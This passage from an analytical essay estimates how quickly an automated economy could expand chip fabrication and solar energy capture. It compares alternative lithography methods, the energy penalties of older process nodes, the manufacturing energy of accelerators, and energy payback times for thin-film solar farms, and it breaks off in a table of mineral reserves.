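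Canon claims on its product page, *FPA-1200NZ2C*, that its nanoimprint machine prints features of 14 nanometres and aligns each layer with the one below to within 4 nanometres. That alignment is probably too coarse for the most advanced processors. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, use a rule of thumb that the alignment error should be at most a tenth of the feature size, or 1.4 nanometres here, and put the error of ASML's latest EUV machines at about 0.9 nanometres. Canon's first official customer, a research consortium in Texas, ordered the machine for development and prototypes. According to van Gerven (2024), in *Canon finds first customer for nanoimprint tool*, Canon hoped to sell 10 to 20 a year within three to five years.

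Electron beams can draw finer lines than any of these machines and need no mask, but they are slow because each beam draws the pattern spot by spot. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 700 trillion spots 10 nanometres across, so a beam that exposed a billion of them a second would take eight days to cover one layer. Using many beams at once would shorten this. A Russian start-up claims its design would cut the time per wafer from as much as two weeks to about five minutes, according to TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world*. The company has tested the electron source but has no complete machine. Even at five minutes, the machine would take about 18 times as long per wafer as an EUV scanner.

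X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light, so they could print the finest layers in a single exposure. The American start-up Substrate says it has printed 12-nanometre features using light from a particle accelerator. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect the machine to cost around $40 million, compared with $400 million for ASML's most advanced model. Substrate claims it will halve the cost of leading-edge wafers, but they find a saving of about 25% under the most favourable assumptions. They call the evidence scarce, and their assessment isn't fully independent because SemiAnalysis has worked with Substrate since 2022.

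X-ray lithography also has physical problems. An X-ray photon carries more energy than an EUV photon, so the same dose contains fewer photons, and chance variations in where they land can leave a feature missing. X-rays can also pass through the coating and damage the transistors beneath. IBM had X-ray lithography working in the early 1990s, but the industry still chose EUV, according to TechInsights. Experts cited in 莊's *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影* say Substrate would need at least five more years to reach volume production.

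| Method | Smallest feature | Wafers per hour | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, for comparison | 13 nm | up to 220 | Volume production |
| 365 nm light | about 350 nm | 130 (200 mm wafers) | Volume production of simple chips |
| Repeated DUV patterning | about 16 nm (half the line spacing) | Falls with each extra exposure | Phone chips and AI accelerators |
| Nanoimprint | 14 nm (Canon's claim) | 90 (from an earlier Canon paper) | Research and prototypes |
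| Many electron beams | under 10 nm in laboratories | about 12 (start-up's claim) | No complete machine for volume production |
| X-rays | 12 nm (Substrate's claim) | Undisclosed | Test patterns |

The 90 wafers an hour for nanoimprint is the combined output of four imprint stations working side by side, according to Patsnap. Only repeated DUV patterning has produced AI processors for sale, so it is the only alternative an economy could start copying now.

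### Fabs that fit in a room

Another approach is to shrink the fab. Japan's Minimal Fab uses wafers half an inch across and machines less than 30 centimetres wide. In *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product*, Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues (2016) say that it needs no clean room and that its target cost is a thousandth of a conventional fab's. The Japanese space agency, JAXA, used the system to make circuits intended for spacecraft and reported that the equipment ran automatically and its operators needed no special skills (JAXA, 2019).

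Minimal Fab also shows how much time wafers spend waiting in an ordinary fab. According to Nanoindustry, a batch passes through about two steps a day in a conventional fab, compared with about 30 in Minimal Fab. A 300-step process would therefore take ten days instead of five months. Automated fabs of any size could gain from shorter queues, though they would need spare machines to shorten them.

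Minimal Fab's half-inch wafers are too small for large processors. Each has an area of about 1.2 cm², while Nvidia's H100 measures 8.1 cm². Nanoindustry puts the system's capacity at about 10,000 wafers a week, equal in total area to 17 standard wafers. Yokogawa offers the system for prototypes, small orders and training in *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production*. Japan has revived it to train chip workers, according to Shen's *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent*.

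The American company Nanotronics planned something closer to a factory that could multiply. Its Cubefabs would arrive in shipping containers. Fudzilla reports that the company claimed each could be built in under a year and run with about 30 people, and that four would cost less than $100 million. Nanotronics has since renamed itself CubeFabs, and its first product is gallium oxide, a material for power electronics. Harper notes in *Nanotronics promises modular, shippable chip fab facilities* that the fabs won't make computer processors or GPUs any time soon.

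InchFab, another American start-up, sells container-sized systems for $5–15 million that process four-inch wafers. Its founder says lithography is the systems' main limitation, according to TechRadar's *American startup thinks small wafers could break the semiconductor industry*. Small fabs can be built faster and need fewer specialists, but they would still need one of the machines in the table to print fine patterns.

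### Where the energy goes

A chip computes by charging and discharging tiny wires and transistors. The energy it turns into heat each time it charges one and empties it again is

switching energy = C × V²

where C is the capacitance, which measures how much charge the part holds per volt, and V is the supply voltage. Suppose engineers halve every dimension of a circuit. The capacitance halves too. If they can also halve the voltage, the energy falls to an eighth (½ × ½²), but if the voltage has to stay the same, it falls only to a half.

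For decades chipmakers lowered the voltage as they shrank transistors, a pattern called Dennard scaling. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the 1980s to about 1.2 in the mid-2000s, which by itself cut switching energy 17-fold. This pattern ended around 2006, as Splitting Infinity notes. Below a certain voltage, a transistor either slows down or leaks too much current when it is off. In the twenty years since, voltages have fallen only to about 0.7, which cut switching energy by another factor of three.

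Newer AI chips have nevertheless become much more efficient, mostly through better design. The table uses Nvidia's ratings for the plug-in card versions of four accelerators, all doing 16-bit arithmetic. *Defying Moore*, an article that compares chip nodes, estimates how much power the same circuit would draw at each node, and the table's process gains come from those estimates. The design gain is the rest of the improvement in efficiency.

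| Chip | Node | Trillion operations per joule | Total gain | Gain from process | Gain from design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 16nm | 0.075 | – | – | – |
| V100 (2017) | 12nm | 0.45 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| A100 (2020) | 7nm | 1.25 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| H100 (2022) | 5nm | 2.16 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Peak efficiency, which real programs don't reach, rose 29-fold from the P100 to the H100. The newer manufacturing process contributed a factor of about three and design a factor of nearly ten, mainly because the V100 introduced circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. Comparing old chips with new ones therefore greatly exaggerates the penalty of an old process, since a new chip made at 16nm could use most of what designers have learned since 2016.

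*Defying Moore* describes a specialised 12nm chip that would beat the A100 on standard AI tests while using about a sixth or a seventh of the energy. The chip has only been simulated, but if the design works, it would also work at 5nm and use less energy there, so the older process would still use more energy for the same design.

Patel argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast that arithmetic ratings understate the advantage of newer chips. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip but only about one between neighbouring chips. An older process fits fewer circuits on each chip, so more data has to move between chips, which is slower and takes more energy. He says Nvidia's Blackwell chips run two large models about 20 times faster than the previous generation when the models must answer quickly. He notes that both generations use the same node,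 so this gap comes from design and networking, but he argues that some of those improvements cannot move to 7nm. The factor of three for 16nm is therefore probably too low for large models that must respond fast, and more realistic for work that can wait.

### Ten times the energy, half the doubling time

An economy can run out of either chips or power, so

compute = the smaller of (chips × operations per second per chip) and (power × operations per joule)

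A simple process makes compute grow faster if its fabs multiply faster, but it always lowers the maximum compute that a given energy supply can run. For illustration, suppose that the stock of advanced chips doubles every two years, while the stock of simple chips doubles every year but uses ten times the energy per operation. One unit of compute is what 1 gigawatt of advanced chips can do. Both stocks start at one unit, which takes 1 gigawatt with advanced chips and 10 gigawatts with simple ones. The economy can supply at most 1,000 gigawatts.

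| Year | Compute, simple chips | Power, simple chips (GW) | Compute, advanced chips | Power, advanced chips (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 160 | 4 | 4 |
| 6.6 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 13.3 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 19.9 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Simple chips lead by a factor of ten when they reach the power ceiling, then stop growing. The advanced chips catch up after 13.3 years and end with ten times as much compute as the simple ones. This final difference, about 3.3 doublings, would be the same for any power ceiling.

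A tenfold energy penalty relative to 5nm corresponds roughly to a 28nm process, which fabs can print in single DUV exposures. TSMC advertised an improved version of its 16nm process as using 70% less power than 28nm at the same speed, and *Defying Moore* estimates that 16nm uses three times as much energy as 5nm. On the same estimates, a 16nm process would end 1.6 doublings short of 5nm, and a 7nm process without EUV only half a doubling short.

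The assumption that simple fabs double twice as fast has less support. They don't need EUV mirrors or light sources, and 28nm fabs also skip most repeated patterning. But they still need DUV scanners, clean rooms, pure chemicals and months of processing, and there is no data on how fast they could multiply in an automated economy.

### When to switch

Power-hungry chips become expensive well before power runs out. At Binder's prices, a gigawatt of current servers costs roughly $35 billion, including about $12 billion for the data centre around them. Assume, for illustration, that the power station adds $2 billion. If buildings, cooling and power supply grow in proportion to the power used, a tenfold energy penalty raises the combined cost of the data centre and power station from $14 billion to $140 billion. The simple chips would then cost nearly four times as much to install as the advanced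 ones, even if the chips themselves were free. If the simple chips were free, the two options would cost the same at a penalty of about 2.6, which corresponds to a process somewhere between 12nm and 16nm.

An economy that could not buy enough advanced chips would still have good reason to start with simple ones despite the expense, at least until AI workers became common enough to push wages down. If 400 watts of current servers match one brain, as Binder assumes, a gigawatt could do the work of 2.5 million people. At $40,000 a year each, that work would be worth $100 billion a year, enough to repay the $140 billion in about 17 months.

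The quickest start would be to reuse existing fabs. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested switching 7nm capacity to AI chips, and guessed that this capacity was about 150,000 wafers a month. If each wafer held 65 chips, and all of them worked and drew 400 watts like an A100, this would add 47 gigawatts of chips a year, though memory makers would have to supply far more fast memory. Patel thought the industry might do this if compute became valuable enough, but considered it unlikely.

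The economy should begin expanding advanced fabs long before simple chips use up its power. In the example, if advanced chips start growing only when power runs out in year 6.6, they do not catch up until about year 20. An economy that expands both types from the start can power advanced chips first and let simple ones use the rest. By year 13.3 it has 190 units of compute, compared with 100 from either type alone.

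Simple chips would remain useful for longer if the power supply kept growing. If the economy started with 100 gigawatts, instead of a fixed 1,000, and doubled its power every two years, simple chips would still use all of it from year 6.6, but their compute would then grow as fast as the power supply. Advanced chips, also doubling every two years, would provide a tenth as much compute as the simple chips until power growth slowed. After that, each watt moved from a simple chip to an advanced one would support ten times as much computation.

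Simple chips can also help build the advanced fabs. Every chip in the first EUV scanners came from a fab without EUV, so a scanner's control electronics don't need the newest node. Robots that assemble machines can also use older chips. In the example, simple chips provide ten times as much compute in year 6.6 for designing processes and running AI engineers. They cannot replace the precision optics or the trial wafers that a new process needs.

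China is already attempting this sequence with human engineers. Patel expects it to have fully domestic DUV machines and working EUV machines by 2030, but not to be making EUV machines in quantity by then. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working EUV machine to mass production in fabs.

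## The energy needed to make chips

Fabs and finished chips share one power supply, so electricity that goes into making chips cannot run them. Running an accelerator over its lifetime takes far more energy than making it. But when an industry doubles very quickly, most of its chips are new, and manufacturing takes a growing share of the power.

### Where a fab's electricity goes

The machines that process wafers use a little more than half of a fab's electricity. *Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing* (Gallagher, 2025) uses a computer model from imec, a Belgian research centre, to estimate that the other 40–50% in a high-volume fab goes to clean-room air, cooling, water purification and gas supply. Older fabs seem to have used a larger share for clean-room air. *Making Semiconductor Production More Energy Efficient* (Schneider Electric, 2017) cites a McKinsey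 estimate that clean-room heating, ventilation and air conditioning took about 50% of the total and process tools 30–40%.

Analysts may differ on which equipment counts as process and which as support. Vacuum pumps and exhaust burners, for instance, sit outside the clean room but serve particular tools. Edwards, which sells such equipment, puts vacuum and exhaust treatment at 20% of a fab's power in *Fab mitigates carbon footprint with new energy efficiency initiatives*. The burners work at 700–1,000°C. TSMC used to keep its backup burners hot too, but now lets them cool until a main unit fails, which saves 85 GWh across 2,444 units, according to its *2025 Sustainability Report*.

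Gallagher, Ragnarsson and Rolin (2024) report in *Climate-aware semiconductor manufacturing and what that means to lithography* that the lithography scanner uses more energy than any other type of process tool on a 3nm process. *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) explains that less than 3% of a scanner's EUV light reaches the wafer, because the scanner has ten mirrors and each absorbs more than 30% of the light that hits it (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%). The paper proposes a design that would need 92% less electricity to generate the light.

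Imec estimated in 2020 that an EUV scanner draws about ten times as much power as a 193-nanometre machine, but EUV replaces several 193-nanometre exposures and the etching between them. For the finest wiring, imec calculated that the two methods use about the same energy when the EUV scanner prints 110 wafers an hour. Current EUV scanners print up to 220, so making dense chips without EUV probably takes more energy in the fab, as well as producing less efficient chips.

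TSMC has cut the peak power of its EUV scanners by 44%, but the measured saving over a year is at most 8% of a scanner's energy. A lower peak mainly lets a fab use a smaller grid connection.

### How much energy a wafer takes

Newer nodes take more energy per wafer because each wafer goes through more steps. imec's 2020 analysis shows that from 28nm to 2nm, electricity use per wafer rises 3.5-fold and the use of ultrapure water, which rinses the wafers, rises 2.3-fold. imec multiplied each tool's average power by the time a wafer spends in it, and left out the production of raw materials.

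The emissions estimate by Gallagher and colleagues implies a figure for a 3nm wafer. They calculate that making one causes greenhouse gas emissions equal to 1,420 kilograms of carbon dioxide, if the fab treats its waste gases. Electricity causes 72% of this, at 0.509 kilograms per kilowatt-hour:

1,420 × 0.72 ÷ 0.509 ≈ 2,000 kWh per wafer

This includes the fab's support systems. Materials and waste make up another 19% of the emissions, and the calculation above leaves them out.

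TSMC reports that in 2025 it used 34.7 kWh per mask layer, meaning one patterned layer on a 300-millimetre wafer. At that average, a wafer with 60 layers takes about 2,100 kWh and one with 80 takes about 2,800 kWh. The average includes energy from TSMC's research centre and natural gas, which raises it, but also covers many older and simpler layers, which lower it.

A cruder check gives a similar result. TSMC used about 25.6 TWh of electricity in 2024, and Alliance for Water Stewardship's *AWS 000412 TSMC Advanced Fab 3 Taoyuan Certification Report 1* (2025) puts TSMC's capacity that year at over 16 million wafers. That is just under 1,600 kWh per wafer of capacity, averaged across old and new nodes.

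A fab needs a lot of power even when it runs below capacity. Between 2022 and 2023, TSMC's total energy use rose by 10% while its energy use per mask layer rose by 46%, so its output must have fallen by about a quarter. New processes also start out inefficient. In the second year of 3nm production, TSMC made 50% more per kilowatt-hour than in the first. At 5nm, the improvement reached only 60% by the fifth year, short of TSMC's target of doubling (Chao 2026, *TCAN Welcomes TSMC's More Ambitious Net-Zero Pathway*). An industry that copied a mature process could start with most of these savings.

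Older studies disagree widely, largely because they cover different things. Gallagher and colleagues cite a review by Pirson and colleagues (2023), *The Environmental Footprint of IC Production*, for a sevenfold spread in estimates of climate impact. The review compares 27 sources and proposes ten features for describing what a study covers. It finds that the footprint per square centimetre has risen as processes shrank below 130nm.

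Before that, fabs had been getting more efficient by a different measure. Surveys analysed in *Fab Energy Analysis* (Pillai, 2011) show that energy per square centimetre of each mask layer fell by two-thirds between 1997 and 2011. Early life-cycle work also found that running a chip took much more energy than making it. *Challenges and complexities in application of LCA approaches* (2014) reports that use accounted for 94% of the total at 45nm.

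### From a wafer to a working server

If a wafer takes 2,000 kWh and yields 60 working processors, each processor takes 33 kWh. A 700-watt processor uses that much in 48 hours. Low yields raise the figure, because a wafer takes the same energy whether or not its chips work. At the 2% yield used earlier for a fab with many defects, a wafer provides about one working large processor, so making that processor takes the whole 2,000 kWh, enough to run it for four months.

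The fast memory in an accelerator can take more energy to make than the processor. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (Watson, Singh and colleagues, 2026) models an accelerator similar to AMD's MI300X, which has eight stacks of 12 memory chips. The memory chips account for 53% of the manufacturing emissions, and all the logic chips together account for 28%. Watson and colleagues assume that each attachment succeeds 99% of the time, but with so many parts, 11% of packages still fail at final assembly and are scrapped along with their working chips. That adds 13% to the emissions per working accelerator. These figures cover manufacturing only up to the finished package.

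Nvidia's count extends to the board that holds eight H100s. According to *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026), the total is 1,312 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (164 kilograms per H100), and memory accounts for 42% of it.

The broadest count, *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), covers Jean Zay, a French supercomputer with 1,456 H100s. The server around every four H100s adds 1,400 kilograms, twice as much as the four H100s themselves. Storage, power supply and cooling add nearly twice as much as all the servers and H100s combined. The assessment uses Nvidia's figure for the H100s, which it warns is only a partial count.

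Hosts matter less in Google's TPU v5e design, where each host serves two accelerator trays. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) puts a host tray at 782 kilograms and an accelerator tray at 747.

The next table converts the H100 figures to electricity. The first row counts only the fab's electricity. The other rows treat all emissions as if they came from electricity at 0.509 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which is a rough approximation because some come from process gases and burning fuel. The running times in the first two rows assume 700 watts. Those in the last two assume 1.5 kilowatts, which is one H100's share of the power used by the eight-GPU server described earlier.

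| What the count includes | Emissions per accelerator (kg) | Electricity (kWh) | Equivalent running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor only | 24 | 33 | 2 days |
| Processor, memory and share of the board | 164 | 320 | 19 days |
| The above and the server | 514 | 1,010 | 28 days |
| The above and storage, power supply and cooling | 1,490 | 2,930 | 81 days |

The highest estimate is about 90 times the lowest, mostly because it covers more equipment. The estimate in the last row is probably too high for chips in a large new data centre, because it includes a full share of the power and cooling systems for each H100, even though those systems last 20 to 25 years.

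### When manufacturing would take most of the power

Suppose *N* accelerators are running, each drawing power *p*, and the stock grows at a rate λ. The industry then makes λ*N* accelerators a year, each of which takes energy *E*. Running the stock takes *Np* and making the new ones takes λ*NE*, so

manufacturing's share of the power = λE ÷ (p + λE)

Making the processor alone takes 33 kWh, which is an average of 3.8 watts when spread over a year. At λ = 1 per year, a doubling about every eight months, manufacturing takes 3.8 watts for every 700-watt chip in use, or 0.5% of the total power. Manufacturing takes half the total when λE equals *p*, which happens when the doubling time is 0.693 times the running time in the table above.

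| What the count includes | Share if compute doubles every year | Share if it doubles about every four months | Doubling time at which manufacturing takes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor only | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.4 days |
| Processor, memory and share of the board | 3.5% | 9.5% | 13 days |
| The above and the server | 5% | 13% | 19 days |
| The above and storage, power supply and cooling | 13% | 31% | 56 days |

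Manufacturing would take most of the power only if compute doubled in days or weeks, which is faster than any fab forecast described so far. Even by the broadest count, doubling compute every year would leave 87% of the power for running chips.

Making a chip takes up to 26 weeks, which raises these shares somewhat. By the same reasoning as for unfinished fabs, this lag multiplies *E* by at most exp(λ/2), which is 1.6 at λ = 1 and 2.7 at λ = 2.

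Once the power supply stops growing, fabs only have to replace old chips. If chips and the equipment around them last five years, a fifth of the stock needs replacing each year, so λ in the formula becomes 0.2. Manufacturing then takes between 0.1% and 4% of the power, depending on the count, so it would hardly lower the final limit on compute.

### The energy in the fab and its tools

These counts mostly leave out the energy that went into building the fab itself. Binder measures this with a breakeven time, the time a plant must run before the energy that has passed through it, including the energy in its materials, equals the energy that went into building it. He estimates 151 days for a lean fab that makes simple silicon power switches and lasts a year, and 235 days for the present American semiconductor sector running around the clock. The 151-day estimate is less trustworthy because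 an AI model drew up the lean fab's design.

In an economy growing at a rate λ, plants have been running for an average of 1/λ years, so faster growth spreads the energy in a fab over fewer chips. If *B* is the breakeven time in years, the energy per chip becomes

E × (1 + λB)

At λ = 1, this adds 41% to *E* with the lean fab and 64% with the present sector's figure. For the processor alone, manufacturing's share of the power rises from 0.5% to 0.8% or 0.9%.

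The fab matters much more when growth is very fast. With the fab included, manufacturing the processor would take half of the power at a doubling time of 13 days for the lean fab, or 16 days using the present sector's figure, instead of 1.4 days. With memory and the board included, and a breakeven time of 235 days for every factory involved, the threshold rises from 13 days to 54. If the factories that make cooling and power equipment also had that breakeven time, which is a deliberately high assumption, manufacturing in the broadest count would take half of the power at a doubling time of about four months, which is Binder's fastest rate for an economy using existing methods.

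TSMC's accounts suggest that leading fabs take longer to break even than the sector average. In 2025 TSMC began counting more of the emissions from its suppliers and customers. The new count includes 22.4 million tonnes that apparently come from capital goods such as equipment and buildings, twice the 11.1 million from its purchased electricity. If TSMC's fabs grow and wear out at a combined 29% a year, the rate assumed earlier for a chipmaker, the emissions from making all its plant would total about 77 million tonnes. Running the fabs and supplying them with materials and fuel emits about 26 million tonnes a year, so the breakeven time would be roughly three years.

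With that figure, manufacturing the processor alone would take half of the power at a doubling time of about a month, and 2% at λ = 1. Three years may be too long, because companies often estimate emissions from capital goods based on what they spend, and much of the price of a scanner pays for research and profit. Binder's 235 days is probably too short for a leading fab, because his capital data are coarse.

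### When one grid runs short

Chipmaking uses little of the world's energy, judging by its emissions. Gallagher and colleagues estimate that chipmaking and its supply chain emit 185 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 0.5% of the global total of 37 billion tonnes.

In Taiwan the share is far larger. TSMC's fabs there used 2,940 GWh of renewable electricity in 2025, which was 11.4% of their total, so they used about 25.8 TWh in all. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reduces peak power consumption of EUV tools by 44%* (2025) puts the company's share of the island's electricity at around 9%. The state utility Taipower expects the whole chip industry to use about 52 TWh in 2026, or 17% of Taiwan's electricity, and 30% by 2035, according to TrendForce.

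Forecasts for TSMC alone differ. Data Center Dynamics' *TSMC could account for 24% of Taiwan's electricity consumption by 2030* takes that figure from S&P Global. Taipower expects the entire industry, of which TSMC is now about half, to use 24% in 2030, so S&P's figure looks too high. Chao estimates that TSMC will use about 40 TWh in 2030. If the island's demand grows by 2.5% a year, as the government forecasts, that would be about 12% of the total. Chao also calculates that TSMC's energy savings in 2025 offset only 28% of the growth in its electricity use.

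If Taiwan's chip industry doubled every year, the first doubling would need another 52 TWh a year, or 5.9 gigawatts of constant power. Taiwan News reports that Taipower's chair expects the industry to need a little over 5 gigawatts more by 2030. The government plans nearly 26 gigawatts of new gas and other thermal power stations, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan raises power demand forecast on AI, chip industry growth* (2026). If all of these stations ran constantly and supplied only fabs, they would support between two and three doublings.

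Taipower already wants chipmakers to favour cities that support new power plants. SEMI, the industry's trade association, notes that some fabs elsewhere have built their own power stations. Chipmakers can also build fabs in another country, as TSMC did in Arizona.

Data centres need far more electricity than fabs, but the two can be far apart. Taipower's chair puts a fab's demand at about 200 megawatts. At 2,000 kWh per wafer, that is enough for about 880,000 wafers a year. If each wafer held 60 working 700-watt processors, one year's output would draw 37 gigawatts. Memory production and lower yields would reduce the ratio of data-centre demand to fab demand, but a country with little spare power could still run fabs and export the chips to places with more.

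## How fast energy capture could replicate

Sending chips to places with spare power works only until that power is used up. After that, compute can grow no faster than the energy supply, and building solar farms and power stations itself takes energy.

### Payback time as a speed limit

Energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to deliver as much energy as its construction used. Suppose a solar farm delivers power P and takes energy E to build, so its payback time T is E/P. A stock of N farms delivers N × P. If all of that energy went into building more farms, it would be enough for N × P/E, or N/T, new ones a year. Therefore

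growth rate ≤ 1/T

and the doubling time is at least 0.693 × T. With a payback time of one year, the stock cannot double in less than 8.3 months, and at that pace it supplies no power for anything else. If only a tenth of the output goes into new farms, doubling takes about seven years.

Silicon solar panels now have an energy payback time of about a year. *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht, 2022) gives 1.2 years for a European rooftop system with silicon panels and 0.9 years for one with thin cadmium telluride panels. A later update found about one year for every type it covered, according to pv magazine India's *IEA PVPS releases fact sheet on environmental life cycle assessment* (2024), and *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) also gives about a year for silicon. Payback time depends heavily on location. Pv magazine's *India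 offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports 0.44 years in India and 1.42 in Canada for the same Chinese-made panel. Evwind's *Life cycle analysis of a wind turbine* gives 13 months for a large Vestas wind turbine.

Binder compares published estimates in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* and finds energy payback times of around a year across present-day energy production. Gas and nuclear plants could have much shorter payback times if the only energy counted were that used to make their construction materials. A gas plant contains roughly 30 tonnes of steel and 100 tonnes of concrete per megawatt, and a nuclear plant roughly 40 and 200. At 13 megajoules per kilogram of steel and 0.8 per kilogram of concrete, making these materials takes about six days of the gas plant's output and nine days of the nuclear plant's. Turbines and reactor vessels take more energy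 to make than raw steel, and estimates that also count mining, enriching fuel and dismantling the plant are far higher.

Most published energy payback times for solar panels are calculated by counting each unit of electricity as the larger amount of fuel a power station would have burned to generate it. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) assumes that 35% of the fuel's energy becomes electricity. If manufacturers replaced all their fuel with the same amount of electrical energy, a published payback time of one year would become between 1 and 2.9 years, depending on how much fuel they had used. These adjusted figures are the relevant ones for an economy that runs on solar power alone.

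### Why solar power would slow growth at first

Binder calculates a payback time for every sector, using the input-output tables and the fully automated economy described earlier. A sector's payback time is how many years of its own output it takes to build its capital, including the capital its suppliers use. He compares the present energy system with one in which electricity replaces all fossil fuels and comes from large solar farms.

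| Sector | Payback, present energy (years) | Payback, all solar (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 0.082 | 1.57 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Compute | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| **Maximum growth rate of the economy (per year)** | **1.15** | **0.48** |

With solar power, electricity has a payback time of 1.57 years, by far the longest of any sector. That alone limits growth to 0.64 per year (1/1.57), and the other sectors' needs reduce it to 0.48. The economy's shortest doubling time rises from about seven months to 17. Doubling the power supply every year would take 109% of its output, so panels built with today's methods could not support the yearly doubling that Binder forecasts for the whole economy.

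Part of the increase from 0.082 to 1.57 arises because the two figures cover different energy uses. The electricity sector's payback time leaves out the fuel that steelworks and cement kilns burn today. Once those plants run on electricity, the payback time includes all the energy used to build a solar farm. Binder finds that free energy would raise the maximum growth rate under the present system only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

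The payback time of 0.028 years for compute, about ten days, measures only how much compute the economy uses up in making more compute. It doesn't show that chip factories can copy themselves quickly. By the same measure, a bakery has a very short payback time because building a second bakery takes hardly any bread, even if the oven takes months to arrive. A fab likewise needs mirrors, lasers and clean rooms far more than it needs chips, and the figure leaves out the time spent waiting for them. A sector with a long payback time must grow slowly, but one with a short payback time may also grow slowly if it has to wait for other inputs.

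### A solar farm made of film

Payback time depends on the mass of material in each part and the energy needed to make a kilogram of it. The energy per kilogram cannot fall far for the main metals, since the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum. Binder therefore reduces the mass. Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years, but if the stock of panels doubles every few weeks, a lighter panel that lasts one year is good enough.

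His panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 0.1 kilograms per square metre, compared with 11.6 for the conventional panel that Fraunhofer ISE describes. Two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, generate the current. One captures visible light and the other near-infrared. Both are half a micrometre thick, so they take little energy to make. Plastic accounts for nearly half of the panel's embodied energy, and the thin aluminium oxide films that keep out moisture account for another 29%.

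Binder expects the panel to deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site that receives 200, assuming 25% efficiency and a further fifth lost to dust, heat and wiring. Making the panel takes about 4.1 megajoules per square metre, which it generates in little more than a day, though recovering the energy used to make the rest of the system takes longer.

| Part of a system with storage, 1,000 km from its users | Embodied energy (MJ per delivered watt) | Days of payback |
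|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables in the field and converters | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Transmission line | 0.50 | 5.8 |
| Storage | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **0.90** | **10.4** |

Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare. The converter raises the voltage so that the long-distance line can be thinner. It needs power chips, so even this simple energy system would depend on fabs, though not advanced ones. Binder chooses ordinary silicon for the chips because crystals of silicon carbide, the better material, grow too slowly. From the converter, bare aluminium wires on steel towers carry the power at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential.

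Iron-air batteries supply the power at night. When they charge, electricity turns iron oxide into iron, and when they discharge, the iron reacts with air and rusts. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, while lithium-ion batteries return 85–90%. But iron ore takes so little energy to produce that building an iron-air battery takes only 3.8 megajoules per megajoule stored. Batteries such as lithium-ion also need about ten times as much material.

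More than half of the embodied energy is in the transmission line. Putting data centres beside the panels would avoid most of that energy and cut the payback time to 4.3 days. Leaving out storage saves energy if the users are nearby, but if they are 1,000 kilometres away, it lengthens the payback time to 12.3 days. Without batteries, the line has to carry the whole midday peak and needs about 2.5 times as much conductor as one with a steady load.

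### From ten days to sixteen

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a doubling in about a week if factories were free and nobody had to wait for materials. Binder adds the factories through their breakeven times, which raise the energy per unit by the same factor, 1 + λB, as for fabs. Adding up all 36 processes that the solar grid needs gives

λ × (T₀ + λS) = 1

T₀ is the payback time without factories, 10.4 days. S is each process's contribution to T₀ multiplied by its breakeven time, summed over all processes, and equals 154 days². The solution is a growth rate of λ = 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Aluminium smelting contributes most to S because the transmission line needs so much aluminium, even though a smelting cell breaks even in 16 days.

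| Costs included | Maximum growth rate (per year) | Shortest doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in the solar system itself | 35 | 7 |
| The same, with supply lags | 29 | 9 |
| Solar system and factories | 20 | 13 |
| The same, with all lags | 16 | 16 |
| Solar system and present-day factories, without lags | 7.8 | 32 |

The lags are short because Binder assumes that every plant is next to its suppliers and that robots never keep material waiting. Refining copper and nickel takes a week, but most other steps take hours. Even with 12 days of transport on every link in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time for all the designs he considers stays between about ten days and a month.

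He also assumes that robots can build most of the factories in two to three weeks and the hottest ones, such as aluminium smelters, in up to five. That is far faster than today, when large smelters take years. If each factory took six months to build and used energy evenly over that time, the equation would give a doubling time of 33 days, or about 51 days if each took a year. Slow construction would therefore add weeks or months to each doubling of the solar industry, but not enough to make it slower than the fabs.

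All of these figures are upper limits on growth. Binder writes that robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains than solar farms and could well limit the economy more, but that less can be worked out about them from first principles. Energy would limit growth even with more advanced machinery. He thinks that even with atomic-scale manufacturing, a grid that stores power overnight and sends it across a country would take weeks to double, though a system that used power where it was collected might take only days.

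### When the minerals would run out

Binder also compares the minerals his design needs with known reserves. The last column of this table divides the reserves by the amount needed per terawatt, which gives the number of terawatts they could support. For comparison, people now use about 18 terawatts of power in all forms.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Needed for 1,000 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out (TW) |
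|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | 61 |
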